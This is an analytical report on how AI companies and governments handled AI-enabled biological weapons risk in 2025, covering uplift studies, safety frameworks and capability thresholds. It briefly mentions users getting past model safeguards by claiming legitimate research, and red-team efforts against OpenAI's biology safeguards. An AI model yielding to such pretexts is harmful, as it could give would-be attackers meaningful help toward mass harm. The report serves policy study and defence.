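# How AI developers and governments responded to AI-enabled biological risk in 2025

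## How AI could add to biological risk, and who could act on it

AI-enabled biological risk is the added chance or scale of biological harm, deliberate or accidental, that comes from people using AI. For example, someone could plan an attack with a chatbot's help, or a well-meaning laboratory's software could propose something more dangerous than the laboratory wanted. In 2023 most discussion was about future models, but in 2025 the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, began to act as though the risk might already be present.

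In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind had seen what it considered an early warning sign, but none of the three had proof that its model would help someone make a weapon.

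### The steps between an intention and a harm

A person who wants to cause biological harm has to get through several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. They need to know what to make and how to make it, obtain materials and equipment, have enough hands-on skill for the laboratory work to succeed, and then release the result in a way that hurts people.

Suppose *k*, *m*, *s* and *r* stand for the chance of getting through each stage (knowledge, materials, skill, release), given success at the stages before it, and *N* for the number of people who try in a year. The expected number of harmful events a year is then

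*N* × *k* × *m* × *s* × *r*

Nobody has good estimates of these terms, but separating them helps explain why people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about the danger. If AI triples *k* and changes nothing else, the expected number of events triples, but if *s* is close to zero, the result is still close to zero. AI may also increase *N*. Sandbrink (2023) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that more people may try laboratory work if AI makes it look achievable.

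AI helps most clearly with knowledge. A language model can pull together scattered material, explain it at the reader's level and raise points that the reader did not know to ask about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full edition of the safety report, cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the leading model scored only 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. The test also measured only how well they answered questions, not whether they could complete an experiment.

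AI can do less to help with materials, because software cannot supply physical things. Much modern biology depends on made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and Chan and colleagues treat this purchase as the point where a digital design becomes a real molecule. It is therefore a natural place for synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders and customers before shipping. AI can still affect this stage indirectly, since design tools can produce sequences that the checks fail to recognise.

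Hands-on skill is the most disputed stage. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. Sandbrink expected chatbots to remain largely unable to teach muscle memory, such as the steady use of a pipette. But an AI assistant could pass on undocumented tweaks to a procedure, because someone can put them into words.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble parts of virus research. Half had the internet alone, and half also had leading language models. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Because so few people finished in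 either group, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The models tested are also now more than a year old. Chan and colleagues also cite researchers who think tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than others claim.

Automation could also weaken that barrier. In three laboratory experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote the scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. If machines take over the manual lab work, *s* can rise without anyone learning to do it.

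There is the least public evidence about release. Weapons treaties, security law and the danger of publishing the findings restrict research on it. Bengio and colleagues note that scientists therefore often study harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and that much of the relevant data is classified.

### Language models and biological design tools

So far "AI" has mostly meant general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots. Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tool" for a different class of system, which learns from biological data and helps design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models let more people do what specialists can already do, while design tools let the most skilled people do things that nobody could do before. In the terms above, language models mainly raise *N*, *k* and perhaps *s*, while design tools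 raise the damage from a single event, which the formula leaves out. Sandbrink worried most about the combination, which would put these new capabilities within reach of more people.

Chatbots and biological design tools also call for different controls. A chatbot takes requests in ordinary language, so its developer can train it to refuse some of them. Most design tools take in and produce sequences or structures. They have no representation of what the user intends, as Chan and colleagues explain, so refusal makes little sense for them. Their controls have to apply to the training data, the output and who gets access.

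Many developers of design tools publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. A separate survey, which Chan and colleagues describe, counted 1,107 tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those that the surveyors judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. That percentage is based on a small number of tools. Bengio and colleagues give the dangerous share as 23%, which is about 13 of the 57 tools, eight of them open.

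In 2025 researchers used the Evo family of AI models, which are trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and experiments had confirmed that it worked. A new pathogen would need several other traits to be dangerous.

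The two classes overlap more now than when Sandbrink distinguished them. General-purpose models can now operate specialised biological tools for a user, and Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude, working on its own, designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. A novice may therefore be able to use a design tool through a chat window. It is unclear how much this helps novices in practice, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on it.

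### Who gains, and whether they mean harm

Researchers measure AI's contribution as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found may sound alarming but provide no uplift.

Novice uplift is uplift for people with little training, and expert uplift is uplift for specialists. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Results for novices depend heavily on the task. In a 2026 study of on-screen biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, a far larger gap than any Hong and colleagues found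 in the laboratory.

Whether novice or expert uplift matters more is still disputed. Novice uplift would increase the number of people able to do harm. Expert uplift would help far fewer people, but a modest gain for a group with trained staff and a working laboratory could do more damage than a large gain for someone with neither. The distinction matters in practice because companies use it in their capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger safeguards.

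Accidents and misuse need separate treatment. Biosecurity means preventing deliberate or unauthorised harm, while biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release in legitimate work. An account check may stop a stranger with bad intentions, but it does not stop an authorised scientist's software from returning a hazardous design because its goal was poorly specified. Laboratories guard against that risk with containment, review before the work starts and human approval at critical steps.

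The underlying problem is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve good and bad ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models to predict how the virus might change to escape people's immunity, which helps vaccine makers prepare. The same kind of forecast could interest someone who wanted a virus that vaccines do not stop. If developers removed this ability altogether, vaccine makers would lose it too, so most proposals focus on who is using a model, for what purpose, and what they can obtain afterwards.

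### What each actor controls

Developers decide what data a model is trained on, which requests it refuses, who may use it, and whether to publish its weights. Once they publish the weights, they can no longer monitor use or withdraw access.

DNA suppliers can refuse an order, whatever software the customer used to design it. But each supplier sees only its own orders, and a laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser may not need a supplier. Funders control which research begins and can attach conditions to their money. When the US government first used conditions on federal grants to govern DNA purchases, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that such conditions reach most biological research but miss a lone attacker who takes no federal money.

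Governments can make rules that bind everyone else, but in the United States they have done so only in some areas. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. The only enforceable federal penalties it identifies come from a programme that covers certain listed agents and toxins. The White House's DNA screening policy of November 2026 places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers.

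### Where policy stood in January 2025

At the start of 2025, there were two main attempts to involve frontier developers in addressing AI-enabled biological risk, one by the US government and one by the developers themselves.

In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Biden administration told the US Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and what they found when they tested whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons.

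Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The order also commissioned two studies of AI and biological risk and led to the 2024 US framework for screening DNA orders.

President Trump revoked the order and 77 other orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He also told officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty and made the future of the screening framework uncertain.

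On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which did not depend on a US order. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies also had to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that point.

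The agreement was strongly worded but voluntary. The companies set their own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and the text has no penalty for missing the deadline. It also does not mention biology. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the summit but did not sign the countries' agreement.

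Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, but compliance was partial. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a December survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen.

The main events of 2025 were these:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | White House |
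| February | Paris hosts the summit that was the deadline for the Seoul safety frameworks | Bengio and colleagues |
| April | Researchers publish a virology test on which the leading model outscores specialists | Chan and colleagues |
| May | President Trump orders a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research (work that can make pathogens more harmful) until new rules exist | Chan and colleagues |
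| May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model with "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards | Bengio and colleagues |
| June to August | 153 novices take part in a laboratory trial of AI assistance | Hong and colleagues |
| July | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent with its "High capability" safeguards | Bengio and colleagues |
| July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which includes measures on DNA screening | Chan and colleagues |
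| August | Google DeepMind releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with added safeguards after an early warning in testing | Bengio and colleagues |
| August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 with "High capability" safeguards | Bengio and colleagues |
| August | EU duties begin to apply to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Chan and colleagues |
| September | Researchers report working AI-written genomes for viruses that infect bacteria | Chan and colleagues |
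| October | Researchers show that AI-redesigned proteins can slip past DNA screening, and that updated software catches more of them | Chan and colleagues |
| December | METR counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks | METR |

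## Naming biological risk as a priority, and judging what a statement commits anyone to

Researchers often justify work on AI and biology by pointing out that companies and governments already treat it as a priority. For example, Hong and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 report of a laboratory trial that leading developers and governments had singled out the biological risk from AI as "one of the most important emerging risks to study". They cited the International AI Safety Report, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the White House. All five discuss biological risk, but they give it very different weight.

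Anthropic comes closest to the claim. Its post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) called the added risk from AI "an important priority". The post also announced that the company was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study of novices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Both organisations funded the trial by Hong and colleagues, so this is almost certainly the same study, and the paper cites one of its own sponsors as evidence that the subject matters.

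OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts biology ahead of chemistry because biological threats could be more severe, but does not put it ahead of cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the claim less support, because it lists CBRN as one of four risk domains, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research, and never separates biology from the rest of CBRN. It recommends the same level of protection against theft for models with dangerous CBRN, cyber or manipulation abilities, and higher levels for models that greatly accelerate AI research. These levels are not quite a ranking of the dangers, since Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are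 unlikely to be able to steal a model.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) warns, under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity", that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, described the plan's goals as nonbinding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight risks, one of which is biological and chemical weapons. Governments set up the report, but it was written independently and makes no policy recommendations, so it is weak evidence of any government's priorities.

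The sentence is therefore fair if it means that all five included biology in a short list of risks. Only Anthropic's post really supports the stronger claim that biology ranked near the top.

### A scale of commitment

One way to judge a statement is to ask what would count as breaking it. A description of risk, such as "AI could help people make pathogens", may be wrong, but nobody can break it. Nobody can break a forecast either, though people can check it later if it includes a date and a measure. A company can break a conditional promise, such as a promise that if a model reaches some level of ability, the company will hold it back until certain safeguards are ready. How much the promise binds the company depends on who decides whether the model has reached that level, and on whether the company can rewrite the promise.

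A binding duty takes some of those decisions away from the company, because a regulator or court can act against a company that breaches it. A study that a funder has already paid for no longer depends on good intentions, but one grant is little evidence of what will be funded next year. The order is therefore only rough, and a promise that a company keeps may well do more good than a small grant.

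Conditional promises also vary a lot in strength. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it says it will halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. An internal group of company leaders recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

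Google DeepMind keeps more discretion. After a model reaches its CBRN threshold, the company can still release it if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with few safeguards. It can also use weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others use, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This reasoning has some merit, since holding back one model does little good if an equally capable one is freely available, but if every company followed it, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

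Companies can also revise these documents at any time. Google DeepMind published another version on 17 April 2026, and according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* it was the first update without a press release. CBRN remained one of the misuse risks.

### OpenAI's post of 18 June 2025

OpenAI made the clearest forecast of the year in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), where it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology. A model at this level could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. The post gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was a little more specific. He told the news site Axios that OpenAI expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to reach the level (Fortune, 2025).

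OpenAI acknowledged that its tests rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. It also noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. It acted anyway because it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

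Most of the post is about those safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests. For dual-use subjects such as virology, the models give the general public high-level explanations that an expert could use, but leave out the step-by-step detail and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. Monitoring software checks for suspicious biological activity and blocks answers that look unsafe. A blocked answer also triggers an automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police.

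OpenAI hired people to try to get around these defences. It found that most experts at breaking safeguards do not know enough biology to tell whether an answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards, so it put them in teams together for the most sophisticated tests. It had already applied early versions of the measures to o3, which it rated below "High". In this respect the post was stronger than a forecast, because it reported things the company had done.

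OpenAI made its main promise in a footnote, saying it would not release a model that reached "High" until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks, even if this meant delaying the release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features. The company also announced a biodefence summit for July, with government researchers and non-governmental organisations, and said it was developing a way for vetted institutions to use more helpful versions of its models. It mentioned investing in laboratory studies of novices but did not give a sum.

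OpenAI acted on the forecast within two months, releasing ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 with "High" safeguards. The safeguards were a precaution, so they do not show that the forecast was correct. OpenAI itself made the forecast, ran the tests and interpreted the results, so outsiders have little basis for judging the forecast's accuracy.

### The International AI Safety Report on biology

Each edition of the safety report revisits biological risk, so comparing them shows how expert opinion changed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that general-purpose AI did "not present a clear current threat" in biology. The few available studies gave no clear evidence of uplift, but the report described future threats as hard to rule out.

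In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the risk of biological weapons had "taken centre stage" at AI safety summits. They attributed this to the relative ease of obtaining materials and the wide availability of information. Both would be true without AI, and if the information is already easy to find, a chatbot can add less. The passage is better evidence of policymakers' concerns than of AI's contribution to the risk.

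The tone had changed by October, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that preliminary tests indicated that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", though they called the evidence "limited and contested". Their reasons for concern included models that could simplify technical procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors, and safeguards that users could get past, for example by claiming to do legitimate research. They also described AI "co-scientists" that generate hypotheses and design experiments, and cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for researchers and can shorten some from months to hours.

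Many of the studies, however, had no peer review or independent replication, and AI helped more with some stages of weapons development than with others. Tests might also miss much of the complexity of real weapons work. Bengio and colleagues reported significant debate about whether the AI systems of the time would substantially help a realistic attacker.

In the February 2026 edition's shorter summary of the year, Bengio and colleagues wrote that advances in AI's scientific abilities had "heightened concerns" about biological weapons, and pointed to the companies' precautionary safeguards. In about two years, the report's assessment changed from no clear threat to one that companies could not exclude. The two assessments are compatible, and neither is evidence that anyone has used AI to cause biological harm.

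Some of the change came from better models and some from the companies' own decisions, which the later editions record as developments. Hong and colleagues then cited both the companies and the safety report, so anyone who treats these sources as separate signs of concern counts some of the same judgements twice.

### The US proposal at the United Nations

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no inspectors and no standing system for checking compliance. Negotiators spent years drafting one, which the United States rejected in 2001.

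The proposal therefore addressed a real gap, but the speech did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or who would pay. Verification is hard in biology because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons. AI might help analysts compare research papers, trade records and satellite images, but it could not make governments share their data or accept a finding that they had broken the treaty. On the scale above, this was a promise without terms, so it would be hard to show that the United States had broken it.

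The main statements of 2025 compare as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Who made the statement | Kind of statement | What it committed them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Bengio and colleagues | Description | Nothing |
| 15 April | OpenAI, in its framework | Conditional promise | Holding back a "High" model until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 18 June | OpenAI, in its biology post | Forecast, conditional promise and some money | The same promise, a July summit and laboratory studies, with no sum given |
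| 23 July | White House | Description and recommended actions | Nothing enforceable by itself |
| 5 September | Anthropic | Description and money | Co-sponsoring a laboratory trial, with no sum given |
| 22 September | Google DeepMind | Conditional promise | Reviewing safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the CBRN threshold, with wide discretion |
| 23 September | President Trump | Promise without terms | Leading an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention |
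| October | Bengio and colleagues | Description | Nothing |

None of these statements placed a binding duty on developers. The European Union imposed binding duties separately, through rules that began to apply in August.

### Does biology deserve priority?

The argument for singling out biology has four premises: a biological attack could be exceptionally severe, some biological agents spread by themselves, the skill needed is falling, and developers can test how much a model helps. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to choose which risks to track. A risk must plausibly lead to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

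OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It thinks a new agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions. Anthropic describes AI and biological risk as a "low-probability/high-impact" scenario, and a large enough harm deserves attention even if its probability is low. But nobody knows the probability, so severity alone could justify almost any level of spending.

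The companies that describe the danger also have an interest in describing it. A developer that warns its model might help to build a weapon is also telling customers how capable the model is, and smaller rivals may find it harder to afford expensive safeguards. OpenAI ended its June post by predicting that safety and security services would "pencil out for investors". Much of the evidence also comes from the companies. The safety report puts an asterisk beside sources that an AI company published or whose authors are mostly affiliated with AI companies. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited five sources for their list of ways AI might help with a biological weapon, and all five had an asterisk.

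There are some good replies to this. Safeguards cost the companies money and annoy legitimate users, and people with no model to sell, such as Sandbrink, have raised the same concern. The companies' industry body also helped to pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues, and staff from several AI companies helped to design and run it, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the main result was that AI made no significant difference. The companies' interest in dramatic claims is therefore a good reason to want independent tests, but not to dismiss the risk.

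One argument for prioritising biological risk is that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, which most other weapons cannot do. But a virus spreads the same way whether someone released it on purpose or by mistake, so this argument supports attention to accidents as much as to attacks. The companies' commitments, however, are mainly about attacks. OpenAI links its "High" threshold to terrorism by non-state actors, Google DeepMind places CBRN under misuse, and Anthropic wrote that it was focusing on the risk of AI helping non-experts who want to produce biological threats, though it recognised that this was far from the only danger.

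One defence of this focus is that laboratories already have biosafety rules, whereas nobody else could stop a chatbot from helping an attacker. That seems right for a chatbot that answers questions, but it is less convincing for AI that designs experiments or runs equipment, because the software itself could make a mistake. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold partly covers this case, since a model can reach it by completing the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention.

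Anthropic argues that two trends reinforce each other in reducing the skill needed to make a biological weapon. Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment have lowered the material barriers, while AI makes information and know-how easier to get. In Anthropic's trials, people who had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon produced much better plans with Claude than with the internet alone. A better plan doesn't show that someone could carry out the laboratory work, though, and Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift.

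Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in 2025 that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. The tests largely left out the physical obstacles that sceptics care about most. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a more everyday example of the difficulty. Its writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and struggled to understand the results.

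The reply is that weak tests are weak evidence of safety as well as of danger. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its stronger safeguards in May 2025, because the tests showed that the risk was plausible. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because later models and better tools may help novices more. How convincing this reply is depends on how much legitimate work the precautions would prevent. It is a good argument for filters that block a narrow set of requests, and a weaker one for measures that would shut many scientists out of useful tools.

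Biological risk is a practical place to start because researchers can test for it. They can write virology questions, grade plans, and have novices practise on harmless materials. By contrast, OpenAI is only researching nuclear and radiological risks for now, rather than tracking them in the same way, and notes that work on them has to account for the handling of classified information. The danger is that developers will concentrate on whatever they can measure. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends that government testers first choose the outcomes they most want to prevent, with pandemics at the top, then identify the abilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. It argues that running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm would be hard to sustain and could draw attention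 to lesser risks.

Publicity from tests and warnings might also attract misuse. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only after its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. In the earlier formula, publicity could raise *N*, the number of people who try. Researchers respond by limiting what they publish. OpenAI withheld details that might help people get around its safeguards, and Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the ethical risks before publication. These precautions protect the technical details, but they do little about the general message that AI might make such weapons easier to build, which was already in the news by 2025.

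Even if all four premises are true, biology is not necessarily the top priority. Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, but for biology they could report only that companies were unable to rule out the danger. The ranking depends on whether someone gives more weight to harm that is already happening, which favors cybersecurity, or to the worst case, which favors biology. A large company can work on both, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover both. The choice is harder for a government testing body with a small staff, so Hopkins's advice to begin with pandemics matters most there.

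## Setting the level at which a model counts as dangerous in biology

A company can keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model only if it has decided what counts as dangerous. The safety frameworks define this with capability thresholds. The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ subtly in wording, but enough that the same test result could lead to extra safeguards at one company and none at another.

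### From a worry to a rule

A framework starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm and how. For the lower of OpenAI's two biological levels, the scenario is terrorists carrying out more attacks with known biological or chemical agents. The company then decides what a model would have to be able to do to make such attacks much more likely, and that ability becomes the capability threshold. Testers cannot observe a real attack, so they use stand-in tasks, such as questions about fixing a failed experiment, and choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. The framework also sets the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it.

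OpenAI calls the chosen score an "indicative threshold" because crossing it does not prove that a model has reached the capability threshold. Staff report the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a wet-lab study. It uses "holistic judgment" and can discount a test that it thinks was badly designed. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

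A developer's choice of scenario affects its threshold, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the experts the company consulted expected AI to help mainly with long projects that involve repeated questions. Anthropic therefore designed its safeguards to stop sustained help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It did not publish the details of its scenarios because it feared that they might encourage attempts. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold and tests fit the scenario.

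### The thresholds in force in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower one, CBRN-3, applied to models that could "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, in acquiring, making or using these weapons. Models at this level needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which cover both misuse and theft of the weights. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, applied to models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams.

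OpenAI's "High" threshold also concerns novices, whom the company defines as people with a basic technical background. The model must enable them to create a known threat by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would provide. A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

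Google DeepMind had only one CBRN threshold, "CBRN uplift level 1". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind defines this threshold mainly by how much harm would follow, while the other two companies define theirs mainly by what the model helps someone to do.

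Four other companies published frameworks in 2025 that approach the problem differently. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its threshold at expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and distinguishes models that would uniquely enable a scenario leading to one from models that would only give significant help. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tests for significant uplift to someone seeking a CBRN weapon and rates the risk from low to critical. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* sets a numerical limit, requiring the released system to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This limit measures how well the safeguards work, so a model with extensive knowledge of weapons could still pass.

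| Threshold | Who gets help | How much | Compared with what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic science training | Significant help | Not stated in the threshold | Level 3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantial help | Not stated in the threshold | Stricter safeguards than Level 3 |
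| OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | Enough to create a known threat | The tools of 2021 | Stronger security during development, and misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enough to create a highly dangerous new threat, or the whole process | Not stated in the threshold | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
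| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add severe expected harm | Not stated in the threshold | A review of safeguards before release |
| Meta | Low-skilled to highly skilled people, depending on the scenario | Significant help, or uniquely enabling the attack | Existing tools | No release until the risk falls, or a halt to development in the worst case |
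| Microsoft | Anyone seeking a CBRN weapon | Significant help | Not stated in the definition | Further review and safeguards before release if the risk is high or critical |
| Amazon | Non-specialists | Enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Public research and tools | No release without appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | Any user | Answers to one in twenty restricted questions or more | No comparison | No release until the rate falls |

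METR found that only nine of the twelve frameworks published by companies contained capability thresholds, according to Anterola and colleagues.

### Who gets help, and compared with what

Most lower thresholds are about novices, and most upper ones are about experts, but those two groups do not cover everyone. Anterola and colleagues place someone with a relevant master's degree at the upper edge of the lower thresholds. An expert who uses a model to make a known agent more quickly falls under neither of OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI may reason that such a person was already dangerous, but saving a year could make an attack possible for a small team with a working laboratory.

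Google DeepMind describes people by their resources rather than their skill. Anterola and colleagues take a person with few resources to be someone with little training, so they think this wording implies about the same level of expertise as the other companies' wording. But resources and training don't always match, because a virologist may have very little money and a wealthy beginner may be able to hire help.

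Uplift can be relative or absolute. A model that doubles someone's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million provides the same relative uplift as one that doubles it from 10% to 20%, but much smaller absolute uplift. Google DeepMind's threshold is absolute, since it depends on expected harm. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but calculating it requires estimates of how many people would try and how many would die, which can't be obtained by testing a model.

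OpenAI compares its models with a baseline of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. If it used the current internet instead, it would be comparing each new model with last year's AI, and a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold. The fixed date prevents that, but the baseline becomes less realistic every year. Once anyone can download a capable model with no safeguards, a threshold based on 2021 can still require expensive precautions that withhold little from an attacker, who can use the downloaded model instead.

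### How sure a company has to be

A framework also needs a rule for uncertain evidence. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both took the more cautious approach at their lower thresholds, adding safeguards whenever they could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold rather than waiting until they were confident that it had. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had reached CBRN-3, and kept the right to remove them if it later found that the model had not.

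The cautious rule is fairly easy to defend for a lower threshold, because a false alarm wastes some computing power and frustrates some biologists, while a missed warning could lead to deaths. But the rule allows a temporary decision to last indefinitely. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still described the crossing as provisional in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

The same rule would be much more disruptive at an upper threshold. OpenAI, for example, would have to stop developing any model that might be "Critical". Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic called its case for ruling out the upper threshold "less clear" for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not declare that either model had crossed it. Doubt was enough to trigger safeguards at the lower threshold, where they were less disruptive.

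### Whether a rival can loosen the rule

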